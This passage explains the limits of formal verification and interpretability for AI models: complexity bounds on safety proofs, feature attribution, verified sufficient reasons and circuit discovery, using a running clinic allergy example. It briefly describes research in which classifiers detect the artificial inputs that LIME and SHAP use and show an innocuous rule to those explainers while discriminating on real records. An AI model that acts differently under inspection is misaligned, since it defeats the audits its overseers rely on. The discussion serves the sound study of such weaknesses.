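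The narrower aim is realistic. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials, and seL4, a small operating system core, already has a proof of correctness. But these proofs are about protecting a system from the outside world, and the worry about powerful AI is that it might damage the outside world. Proving that a program will never damage anything else would require a description of everything else, including the unknown bugs in other people's databases. The critics are right that no existing method does this, and the list of pathogens avoids the problem only by leaving out new pathogens.

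### What AI-written proofs change

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon be able to find the necessary proofs, and on this point they were right. Donaldson found the best models of late 2025 much better at formal proof than earlier ones. He had never used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but with AI's help he quickly completed a sizeable proof in it. AI also writes good verification software, such as Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition.

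This removes a large practical obstacle, the labor of writing proofs. Donaldson recounts that the seL4 developers wrote about 165,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, and that adding one feature took about a person-year of new proof work. Language models are well suited to this work because the checker rejects any wrong proof they propose.

Donaldson is more sceptical about fully automatic verification because the difficulty there is the number of cases, and a clever language model can't reduce the number of states that a system has. His own project, Keystone, aims to prove that the software serving a language model computes exactly the function that the weights define, which is a well-chosen target because it is easy to specify. Such a proof would rule out many bugs, but if the weights define a function that recommends amoxicillin to an allergic patient, the verified software will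 still recommend it.

A better prover may also find a shorter proof than a person would, but no prover, however intelligent, can get below the length of the shortest proof that exists.

Tegmark and Omohundro's main theoretical argument doesn't account for the length of proofs. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that every statement true in all situations the axioms allow has a proof. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, somebody can violate it. This is correct, but the proof may be a list of every case. For GPT-2 small, a list of all full-length prompts would have about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ entries. Tegmark and Omohundro stress that checking a proof is fast, but the time it takes grows with the proof's length.

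### True rules without short proofs

For some transformers, every proof of a true rule is extremely long. This follows from the result by Bergsträßer and colleagues that the emptiness problem, deciding whether a transformer accepts no text at all, is EXPSPACE-complete for unique-hard-attention transformers. If such a transformer accepts exactly the texts that break a rule, then proving the rule means proving that the transformer accepts nothing.

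Suppose every true claim of this kind had a certificate whose length is at most some fixed power of the transformer's size. Suppose also that a program could check the certificate in polynomial time without ever approving a false claim. Then NP would contain the problem of deciding whether a transformer accepts nothing. But every problem in EXPSPACE reduces to this one, so all of EXPSPACE would lie in NP. (Bergsträßer and colleagues ask whether the transformer accepts something, but the reduction carries over because a program with exponential memory can reverse its answer.)

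NP, in turn, lies in PSPACE, because a program can try all the possible pieces of short evidence one after another and reuse the same memory each time. This would give

EXPSPACE ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE

Some true rules have no short certificate. If every true rule had one, every problem solvable with exponential memory would also be solvable with polynomial memory, and a theorem from the 1960s shows that some are not.

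The same reasoning gives a minimum length for the certificates. A program could search all certificates up to length L using memory polynomial in L. If L always stayed well below exponential, the program would solve EXPSPACE-complete problems with less memory than they require. For infinitely many of these transformers, the shortest certificate must therefore be exponentially long in some fixed power of the transformer's size. This holds for any format a program can check efficiently, including Lean proofs, the case lists that verifiers produce, and formats an AI might invent.

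These transformers can read texts of any length, whereas the clinic's model has far more parameters than its longest prompt has tokens. For models with such proportions, the argument needs the unproven assumption that NP ≠ coNP. If every true rule about a ReLU network had a short certificate, the reduction from 3-SAT would provide one for every formula that has no solution, so NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists think this is false. Assuming NP ≠ coNP is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because P = NP would imply NP = coNP.

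These theorems concern infinite families of networks, so they do not determine the length of the shortest proof for a particular model. A single large model can have a very short proof of a particular rule. Suppose layer normalisation keeps every logit of a model between −B and B, and a developer subtracts more than 2B from the logit of every token that contains the letter x. Those logits are now below −B, so greedy decoding never picks these tokens. This proves that the model will never write "amoxicillin", whatever the prompt and however many parameters it has.

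The modified model can't write "doxycycline" either, and it can still tell the patient to finish her old capsules. A proof of a more useful rule would have to draw on how the model handles allergies. Researchers have built proofs for very small transformers from descriptions of their internal circuits, but nobody knows whether a sufficiently simple and accurate description exists for a large model.

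## Explaining a decision by the importance of its inputs

Even without a proof of the allergy rule, the clinic can ask which parts of a prompt mattered for a particular answer. Feature attribution scores each part of the input, called a feature, by its importance to the output. A feature can be a word, a pixel, or an entry such as a patient's age. People already act on these scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) discusses a study of cancer trials in which researchers took scores close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion made no difference to the trial's result. A score close to zero doesn't justify that conclusion, as an example with three words shows.

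### Four ways to score three words

Suppose a model reads the note "no amoxicillin allergy" and outputs a risk, and the clinic's software withholds amoxicillin if the risk is above ½. Let n, a and l be 1 if the words "no", "amoxicillin" and "allergy" are present and 0 if they are absent. Model A computes

risk = a × l × (1 − n)

The risk is 1 if the note contains "amoxicillin" and "allergy" without "no", and 0 otherwise. The risk for the full note is 0, which is correct.

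The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the output f changes when one feature changes slightly:

score(j) = ∂f/∂xⱼ

At the full note, the gradient is −1 for "no" and 0 for the other two words, because changing them has no effect while "no" is present. (A real language model has no such switches. Gradient methods compute a derivative for every number in a token's embedding and combine these into one score per token.)

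Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input b to the actual input x, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

score(j) = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(b + t(x − b)) dt

If the baseline is an empty note, all three numbers rise together from 0 to 1. When they equal t, the derivative for "no" is −t², which averages −⅓. The derivative for each of the other words is t(1 − t), which averages ⅙.

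LIME runs the model on many altered versions x′ of the input and fits a linear formula to the results. It chooses the weights β that minimise

average of (β · x′ − f(x′))² + λ‖β‖²

where the last term keeps the weights small. The weights are the scores. If LIME uses all eight versions of the note equally and λ is 0, they are −¼ for "no" and ¼ for each of the other words. The fitted formula gives the note "amoxicillin allergy" a risk of ½ where the model gives 1, so it is only a rough approximation.

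Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. With p features, the score is

score(j) = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [f(S with j) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes j. This is the average change in the output when feature j joins, over all the orders in which the features could arrive. Three words have six orders. In four of them, "no" arrives before the other two are both present, and the risk stays at 0 throughout. In the remaining two, the second word raises the risk to 1 and "no" brings it back to 0. The score for "no" is therefore −2/6, or −⅓, and the others get ⅙ each. SHAP, the most widely used software for this, fills in the missing features from a baseline, usually examples from the training data.

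### Different models with the same scores

Model B is a much worse model for the clinic. It computes

risk = a/6 + l/6 − n/3

Both models output a risk of 0 for the full note. But if the note reads "amoxicillin allergy", model A outputs 1 and model B outputs ⅓, so software using model B lets the allergic patient have amoxicillin. No combination of these words takes model B above ⅓. Shapley values don't distinguish the two models.

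| Method | Model A: "no", "amoxicillin", "allergy" | Model B: "no", "amoxicillin", "allergy" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1, 0, 0 | −⅓, ⅙, ⅙ |
| Integrated gradients | −⅓, ⅙, ⅙ | −⅓, ⅙, ⅙ |
| LIME | −¼, ¼, ¼ | −⅓, ⅙, ⅙ |
| Shapley values | −⅓, ⅙, ⅙ | −⅓, ⅙, ⅙ |

The gradient and LIME distinguish the two models in this pair, but they fail on other pairs. For example, a model that computes 1 − n has the same gradient as model A at the full note, but it withholds amoxicillin from every patient whose note lacks the word "no". Three words can be present or absent in eight combinations, so three scores can't determine what a model does on all of them.

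The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline for model A is the note "amoxicillin allergy" instead of an empty note, only "no" differs between the baseline and the full note. Integrated gradients and Shapley values then both give −1 to "no" and 0 to the other words. Scores from either baseline are correct, but they divide up different changes in the model's output, one from an empty note and one from a note about an allergic patient. A user who doesn't know the baseline can't interpret them.

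### What changes for language models

These formulas require a number, but a language model outputs text. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini for a diagnosis based on a list of symptoms, then removed some symptoms and asked again. A second model converted each answer into a list of numbers, and the similarity between the two lists served as the output. A symptom's score therefore reflects its effect on how similar the answers are in wording and meaning, as measured by the second model. This may not be what a clinic cares about, since "take amoxicillin" and "avoid amoxicillin" differ by only one word but give opposite advice.

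There is also no neutral baseline, because a model given an empty prompt still writes something, whereas a team with no players wins nothing. Naudot and colleagues use the model's answer to the empty prompt as the baseline.

Randomly sampling the model's answers causes a further problem. Shapley values should add up to the difference between the output for the full prompt and the output for the baseline, because the output for every intermediate set of symptoms appears in the sum with both a plus and a minus sign and cancels. If the program queries the model again each time it needs an output, the two outputs for the same set can differ and no longer cancel. For the same reason, a symptom that the model ignores will usually get a small positive or negative score instead of zero.

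Naudot and colleagues restore these properties by storing the first answer for each set of symptoms and reusing it. They acknowledge that this can make the model look less random than it is. The scores then depend on one random draw of the answers, and another draw could give different scores.

The number of model calls is a bigger obstacle for long prompts. Even with stored answers, n features require 2ⁿ calls, which is 1,024 for ten symptoms but about 10³⁰ for a prompt of 100 words. A faster method removes one word at a time and takes 101 calls for the same prompt. However, if the prompt mentions the allergy twice, removing either mention alone may change nothing, in which case both get a score of zero.

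A compromise is to compute Shapley values within a small window that slides along the prompt. With a three-word window, a 100-word prompt takes about 800 model calls. The scores are no longer guaranteed to add up correctly, and two words with identical roles can get different scores. In the experiment, which used 4 to 10 symptoms, the sliding-window scores agreed with full Shapley values more consistently than scores from removing one symptom at a time. This was a small illustration with a single model, and it did not test whether the Shapley values themselves were informative.

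### When attribution is no better than guessing

Researchers found practical failures before they had a general theory. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones. The plain gradient changed, but some popular methods for highlighting important pixels produced nearly the same pictures as before, so those pictures could not have reflected much of what the network had learned.

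LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, and in 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this. They built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but switched to an innocuous rule when a record looked artificial. LIME, and less consistently SHAP, then identified the innocuous feature as the important one. The same trick should be possible with language models, since a prompt with half its words missing is easy to recognise.

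Those failures involved particular methods or deliberate deception, but Bilodeau and colleagues used ordinary models to prove a limit for all attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. (This is unrelated to complete verifiers and NP-complete problems.) Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature must get the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties under mild smoothness conditions, and so does the usual version of SHAP.

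A model with one feature shows how the proof works. Suppose the feature is the patient's age, the patient is 40, and the baseline is a patient aged 80. Completeness forces the score for age to be

f(40) − f(80)

Age gets a score of zero in each of three different models. In the first, the risk rises until age 60 and then falls back to its starting value at 80. In the second, it falls until 60 and then rises back. In the third, it never changes. One cannot tell from this score whether the risk would go up if this patient were a little older, because the score depends on what the model does at 80. Linearity extends the argument to many features, since one can build the misleading model as a sum of one-feature functions.

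The theorem compares two possible behaviours of the model within a distance δ of the feature's current value, such as "rising" and "flat". A user sees only the attribution scores and has to decide which behaviour the model has. Let specificity be the user's lowest probability of being right among all models with one behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest probability among all models with the other. Then

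specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip, which ignores the scores completely, achieves ½ + ½. The theorem needs two conditions in addition to completeness and linearity:

- The feature can vary continuously over an interval that extends beyond distance δ, and the baseline has some probability of falling in the part of that interval beyond δ.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain every function that has either behaviour near the input and continues in two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this when the two behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

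The numbers in an embedding vary continuously, but a word is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete features with more than a few values. That would not cover the words in the three-word note, which have only two values each, but Models A and B show that the same problem arises for them too.

The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, so attribution could still work well on networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. The tasks were to predict whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, probably because those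 networks were simple, but every method was close to guessing on images. These results are evidence that the theorem doesn't apply only to contrived functions, although the experiments did not include language models.

The simplest way to answer questions like these is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for an X-ray classifier with a possible watermark of ten pixels. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a significant effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. The clinic needs far fewer runs because it wants to know only whether one allergy entry affects one answer.

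*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, in Lean, that applies when features are strongly correlated. For example, nearly every patient whose record lists an amoxicillin allergy may also have an entry for a past rash. Training the same kind of model twice can then produce one model that relies mostly on the allergy entry and another that relies mostly on the rash entry, with similar accuracy. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to put a different entry first each time, so it can't also be stable across the two models unless it leaves the entries unranked. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn which feature matters in general, but it matters less to a clinic that only wants to understand the one fixed model it has.

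### Sets of inputs that fix the answer

Another kind of explanation makes a claim that one can prove. A sufficient reason is a set of input features that fixes the output whatever the values of the others. In symbols, a set S is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S

For model A and the note "no amoxicillin allergy", the word "no" is a sufficient reason for not withholding amoxicillin, because the risk is 0 whenever the note contains "no". For model B, the empty set is a sufficient reason, because the risk never exceeds ½. An empty sufficient reason means that the decision doesn't depend on the note, which the Shapley values did not show.

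The clinic can check a sufficient reason over its form the same way it can check the allergy rule, by running the model, however large it is. To find out whether the model recommends doxycycline for every sinus infection, the clinic can keep the complaint fixed and run the model with each of the 500 allergies. If the model always recommends doxycycline, the complaint alone is a sufficient reason.

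A sufficient reason can prove the clinic's allergy rule for a given drug. If the allergy entry "amoxicillin" is a sufficient reason for "the answer does not recommend amoxicillin", then the rule holds for amoxicillin however the rest of the form is filled in. Checking this takes only 40 runs, one for each complaint. If the complaint were free text, checking every case would again be infeasible.

### Finding a small sufficient reason

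The whole input is always a sufficient reason, but an uninformative one. The deletion algorithm shrinks it:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
2. Pick a feature and ask a verifier whether the output can change if this feature and all those already freed vary.
3. If it can't, free the feature. Otherwise keep it fixed for good.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

For model A, let the order be "amoxicillin", "allergy", "no". The algorithm frees "amoxicillin" and then "allergy", since the risk stays at 0 while "no" is fixed. It can't free "no", because the remaining possibilities include "amoxicillin allergy", which has a risk of 1. After three queries, it returns the set containing only "no".

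The final set is always minimal, meaning that also freeing any feature in it would allow the output to change, but it isn't necessarily the smallest possible set. Suppose a model withholds amoxicillin if a note mentions anaphylaxis, or if it mentions both amoxicillin and a rash. Given a note that mentions all three, the algorithm has to keep "amoxicillin" and "rash" if it frees "anaphylaxis" first. If it frees "amoxicillin" first, it keeps only "anaphylaxis".

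The basic algorithm makes one verification query per feature, so a 28 × 28 image needs 784 queries, each of which may take exponential time. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared how hard this and related problems are for three kinds of model with binary inputs and outputs: ReLU networks, linear models, and a type of decision diagram that generalises decision trees.

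| Question about one input | Linear model | Decision diagram | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is a given set a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

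A "no" answer to a coNP problem has short evidence, in this case an input that matches the original on the set but gets a different output. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a program could solve any NP problem in a single step, and #P contains the counting versions of NP problems. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is therefore probably harder than verification, and it is hard even for decision diagrams, which people usually consider easy to interpret. Like the earlier theorems, these results concern the worst case and show intractability only if P ≠ NP.

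### How large the networks can be

Anchors, an earlier method, tests samples instead of using a verifier. It looks for a set of features that seems to fix the output, but it doesn't prove that they do. *VeriX* (2022) reports testing Anchors explanations with 1,000 random changes to the supposedly irrelevant parts of each image. Only 37 of 100 explanations passed for handwritten digits, and 15 of 100 for traffic signs.

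VeriX and its successor VeriX+ use the deletion algorithm with a real verifier. They usually let each freed feature change by at most ε, so the guarantee covers only a small region around the input. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the VeriX+ team, speeds up the search by testing many features at once and freeing them all if the verifier proves the whole batch irrelevant. For one network that recognises digits, batch testing and a better feature order cut the average time from 439 to 42 seconds. The average explanation contained about 101 of the 784 pixels.

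Each of these image networks has only 20 ReLU units, according to *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024). VeriX+ also worked on two small transformers, one of which classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For reviews of more than 500 tokens, it found sufficient reasons averaging 15 tokens in about 37 seconds, though the average excludes explanations of 50 tokens or more. In one review that praised "one of the more intelligent children's movies", the words "intelligent" and "movies" were a sufficient reason.

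The proof covers only changes that move the other words' embeddings by a distance of at most 0.05, so it applies to a replacement word only if its embedding is that close to the original's. It doesn't show that the model would still classify the review as positive if someone inserted "not" before "intelligent". Wu and colleagues say their method does not yet scale to large language models, and attribute this to the difficulty of the underlying problem.

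*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) extends verified explanations to a network with 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million parameters. Kimi K3 has about 160,000 times as many parameters. Even on the smaller network, the verifier often runs out of time, so the algorithm has to keep features that may be irrelevant. With the standard method, the explanation for a digit took about four hours and contained on average 452 of the 784 pixels, none of which the verifier had shown to be necessary.

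De Palma and colleagues therefore separate the pixels for which the verifier finds a change that alters the answer from those it can't decide. On the three images they tested, this took about 74 minutes per digit and produced an average of 207 pixels in the first group and 249 in the second. Fixing both groups still guarantees the answer, but because of the timeouts, the explanation may include pixels it doesn't need. *FAME*, by Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, avoids having to choose an order by using bounds to discard irrelevant features.

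### The strongest claim for each method

All of these explanations depend only on how outputs vary with inputs. Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same gradients, Shapley values and sufficient reasons, even if they compute those outputs with completely different arithmetic. The methods therefore cannot identify the decision path in the sense of the arithmetic trace or the pattern of active units.

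| Method | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The output changes at this rate for small enough changes to the feature. The gradient doesn't show how small they must be. |
| LIME | This linear formula fits the model's outputs best on the sampled variations, with a measurable error. |
| Integrated gradients and Shapley values | These scores divide the difference between this output and the baseline's output according to stated rules. For a language model with sampled answers, Shapley values do so only for the answers that the program stored. |
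| Anchors and other sampled sets | The output rarely or never changed in the tests, while these features were fixed. |
| Verified sufficient reason | The output can't change while these features are fixed, for any permitted change to the others. |
| Verified sufficient reason, with timeouts | The same guarantee holds, but some of the fixed features may be unnecessary. |

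## Explaining a decision by circuits inside the model

Explaining how a model reached an answer requires looking inside it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a trained network's weights and activations, a procedure that a person can follow. The explanation is usually a circuit. If the clinic had a small circuit that compares each drug with the patient's allergies, and could show that this circuit always controls the answer, it would have the outline of a proof that the model follows the allergy rule. But most published circuits rest on experiments, and the few with proofs are from small or specially modified models.

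### Finding a circuit by ablation

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". It includes the two attention heads whose stability differed so much in the certificates for GPT-2 small.

To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate all the other components and check whether the model still favours the right answer. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of similar sentences. Their sentences had three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average still carries the information that a name comes next, because that is true of all these sentences, but not which name. They then computed

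faithfulness = 100% × (gap with the rest ablated) / (gap in the full model)

where the gap is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If the full model's gap is 4 and the ablated model's gap is 3, the score is 75%. Their circuit scored 87%, averaged over many sentences.

Other researchers use different replacement values. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Resample ablation, or activation patching, copies the component's output from a run on one other sentence. Patching also works in the opposite direction. A researcher runs the model on the sentence about Gary, copies in the circuit's outputs from the sentence about John, and checks whether the model predicts "Mary" again. A researcher can also change a component's output for only one later component instead of all of them.

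Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have developed automated methods. ACDC, for example, works backwards from the model's output, ablating each connection in turn and removing the ones that make little difference.

### How the score depends on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the GPT-2 circuit with different procedures. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially, and resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, while others gave scores below 0%, meaning that it favours "John".

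One of the scores above 100% came from ablating connections at specific word positions, the procedure that best matches how Wang and colleagues described their circuit. The scores also varied a lot between sentences. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's gap was close to zero. An average of 87% therefore doesn't mean the circuit explains 87% of what happens on each sentence.

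Miller and colleagues show that the "true circuit" can be undefined even when someone knows exactly how the model works, so a better procedure won't always find one. They used a tiny transformer, compiled from a written program, that reports the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its connections carries only information about each character's position, which is the same in every text. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, which changes nothing, so the connection is left out of the circuit, whereas zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection is included. An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer and marked down three automated methods for missing connections like this one. When Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to ablate connections and compared their results with the resample-ablation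 circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly.

The choice of ablation therefore affects which parts of the model the clinic finds. If the clinic ablated components using prompts that list other allergies, it would find the parts that distinguish amoxicillin from other drugs. It could miss the parts that make the model take the allergy list into account at all, because they do the same thing in all these prompts.

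### Attribution graphs

Another difficulty is that a single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so a circuit made of units can be hard to read. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, who work at Anthropic, replace these units with ones that are easier to interpret. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward parts of the model. Its units are also called features, although here the word means something inside the model instead of a part of the input. At each layer k, the transcoder computes its features aₖ from the model's current vector xₖ:

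aₖ = JumpReLU(Wₖ xₖ)

JumpReLU outputs zero when its input is below a threshold. The imitation of the feed-forward output at layer m sums the contributions of features at that layer and all earlier layers. Training minimises the imitation error plus a penalty for active features, so that only about a hundred of up to 30 million features are active for each token. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "the word 'digital'" or "say a word that names a sport".

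Replacing the original model's feed-forward parts with the transcoder produces a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases. A model whose predictions differ half the time is a poor guide to the original, so they make a corrected version for each prompt they study. This version uses the attention weights and normalisation factors from the original model's run on that prompt, and adds error terms to correct everything the transcoder got wrong.

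The corrected version's output matches the original's exactly, but this is no evidence that the explanation is right. A version built with a useless transcoder would also match, because the error terms would correct everything the transcoder got wrong. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the two models may still use different mechanisms.

An attribution graph shows how the corrected version computes its output. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of a connection is the activity of the source feature multiplied by a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. Because even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, a program removes the least influential nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces by 20% the share of the behaviour that the graph explains. The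 graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, which researchers group by hand into a diagram.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, has several paths that together produce 95. One path computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Others estimate the sum, for instance as about 92.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in the original model. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. This appears to support the diagram strongly, but when they reversed the features for "ends in 9", the model answered 91, while the same reasoning would predict 92. They report that such tests across prompts were generally qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. The tests also kept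 the attention weights fixed, so they could not detect effects that work by changing what the model attends to.

For the clinic, the graph's most serious gap is that it doesn't explain attention. It can show that information moved from the word "amoxicillin" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. A model that sometimes fails to attend to the allergy list would break the rule, and the graph would not explain that failure. Error terms are another gap. They have no incoming connections, so a path traced back to one stops there.

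Each of these graphs also covers only one prompt. The transcoder has fixed weights between features that apply to all prompts, but many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues filter the weights using statistics on which features are active together, and acknowledge that this changes which connections look important.

People outside Anthropic can now make attribution graphs with the open library presented in *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), and Anthropic has published graphs that its own staff had not yet analysed. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a method that takes less computation and needs no ablation. They record activations on many inputs and use regression to predict each component from a small number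 of earlier ones. On a benchmark with known circuits, this was as accurate as the leading ablation-based methods and much faster, and they have applied it to models with up to 9 billion parameters. However, regression finds components that vary together, which doesn't show that one causes the other. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that methods that directly optimise faithfulness offer guarantees that theirs does not.

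### Several circuits for one behaviour

A perfect score doesn't identify the circuit, because more than one circuit can get one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they tried to interpret the units in these circuits as logic gates, they found 25 interpretations that fitted exactly.

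They also worked in the other direction, starting from two procedures that a person might write down:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

To test whether the network follows the first procedure, researchers run the network on two different inputs and copy the activations of the units that are supposed to hold the value of "A or B" from one run into the other. They then make the same swap in the written procedure. The procedure passes if its output always matches the network's. Both procedures passed perfectly, so a researcher who had tried only one would have had perfect test results supporting it. There were 159 ways to match the procedures' intermediate values to parts of the network.

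This is a toy network, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss a similar case in which two independent research teams studied the same algorithmic task and published apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if people only want an explanation that helps them predict or control the model. That is reasonable for some purposes, but the clinic would need to be careful. Suppose it finds a circuit that checks allergies perfectly on its own, and it monitors that circuit for faults. If the model can also reach the same answer another way, the monitored circuit might not determine what the patient reads.

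### How hard it is to find a small circuit

The whole network is always a faithful circuit, so a useful explanation has to be small. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find small faithful circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which are networks like the feed-forward parts of a transformer. The basic question is whether some circuit with at most k neurons gives the same output as the full network on one input. Checking a proposed circuit takes one run, but a network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible circuits.

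Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are NP-hard, and that making the network shallower does not generally remove the difficulty. In global versions, the circuit must match the network on every possible input, so checking even one candidate is a verification problem. Some circuit problems are Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as is finding the smallest sufficient reason. The paper also covers the problems of finding neurons that belong to every faithful circuit, neurons whose removal breaks the behaviour, and neurons that change the answer when patched. Many of the problems studied are intractable, and many cannot be approximated efficiently either, even if the answer is allowed to miss the smallest size by a fixed number of neurons. These are worst-case results that assume conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

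Some weaker questions are easy to answer. For example, suppose we remove neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The circuit is faithful at the start and unfaithful once nothing is left, so removing some neuron must make it unfaithful. We can find such a neuron by binary search, testing whether the circuit is still faithful at the halfway point and then repeating this on the half that must contain a change. For the 36,864 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 small, 16 tests would be enough. The result is a quasi-minimal circuit, which is faithful and contains at least one component it can't do without, but may also contain thousands of useless ones.

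Hadad and colleagues distinguish this from three stronger kinds of minimality. Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components whose outputs the network combines with XOR (written ⊕):

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
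|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | all six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ shows why local minimality can be misleading. Removing v₂ alone leaves v₃ uncancelled, so every component looks essential, yet v₂ and v₃ together have no effect. Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as an example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but it is also locally minimal. The full network better shows the difference between quasi-minimality and local minimality, because removing v₆ changes nothing. The two smallest circuits also explain the same output differently, since one copies x₂ and the other reconstructs it from x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂.

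### Circuits verified over a region

Hadad and colleagues use neural network verifiers to find circuits that match the model throughout a region of inputs. Let G be the full network, C a circuit, and α the values that replace the outputs of all the other components. The circuit is input-robust over a region Z if

‖C(z, α) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

This covers every input in the region but only one choice of α. A circuit is patching-robust if, on each input x from a list,

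‖C(x, α) − G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the other components can produce on inputs in Z

The second definition removes much of the arbitrariness that Miller and colleagues found, because the circuit has to work for every replacement value in the range instead of one the researcher chose. To check either property, Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the full network into one network and use the verifier to prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ.

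Their search is the deletion algorithm for sufficient reasons, applied to components instead of input features. It can stop at a circuit that still contains pairs of components that could be removed together but not separately, as in the XOR example. This can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when a circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region includes the input region, and the components can take any combination of their possible values. The reason is roughly that a circuit that works for all values of the components outside it also works when some of them compute their usual values.

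They tested the method on small image classifiers. The components were neurons for the handwritten digit task and filters, which are groups of units, for the other tasks. The table compares the method with the same search using sampled inputs.

| Task | Sampled circuits that are input-robust | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Average time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |
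| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 seconds |
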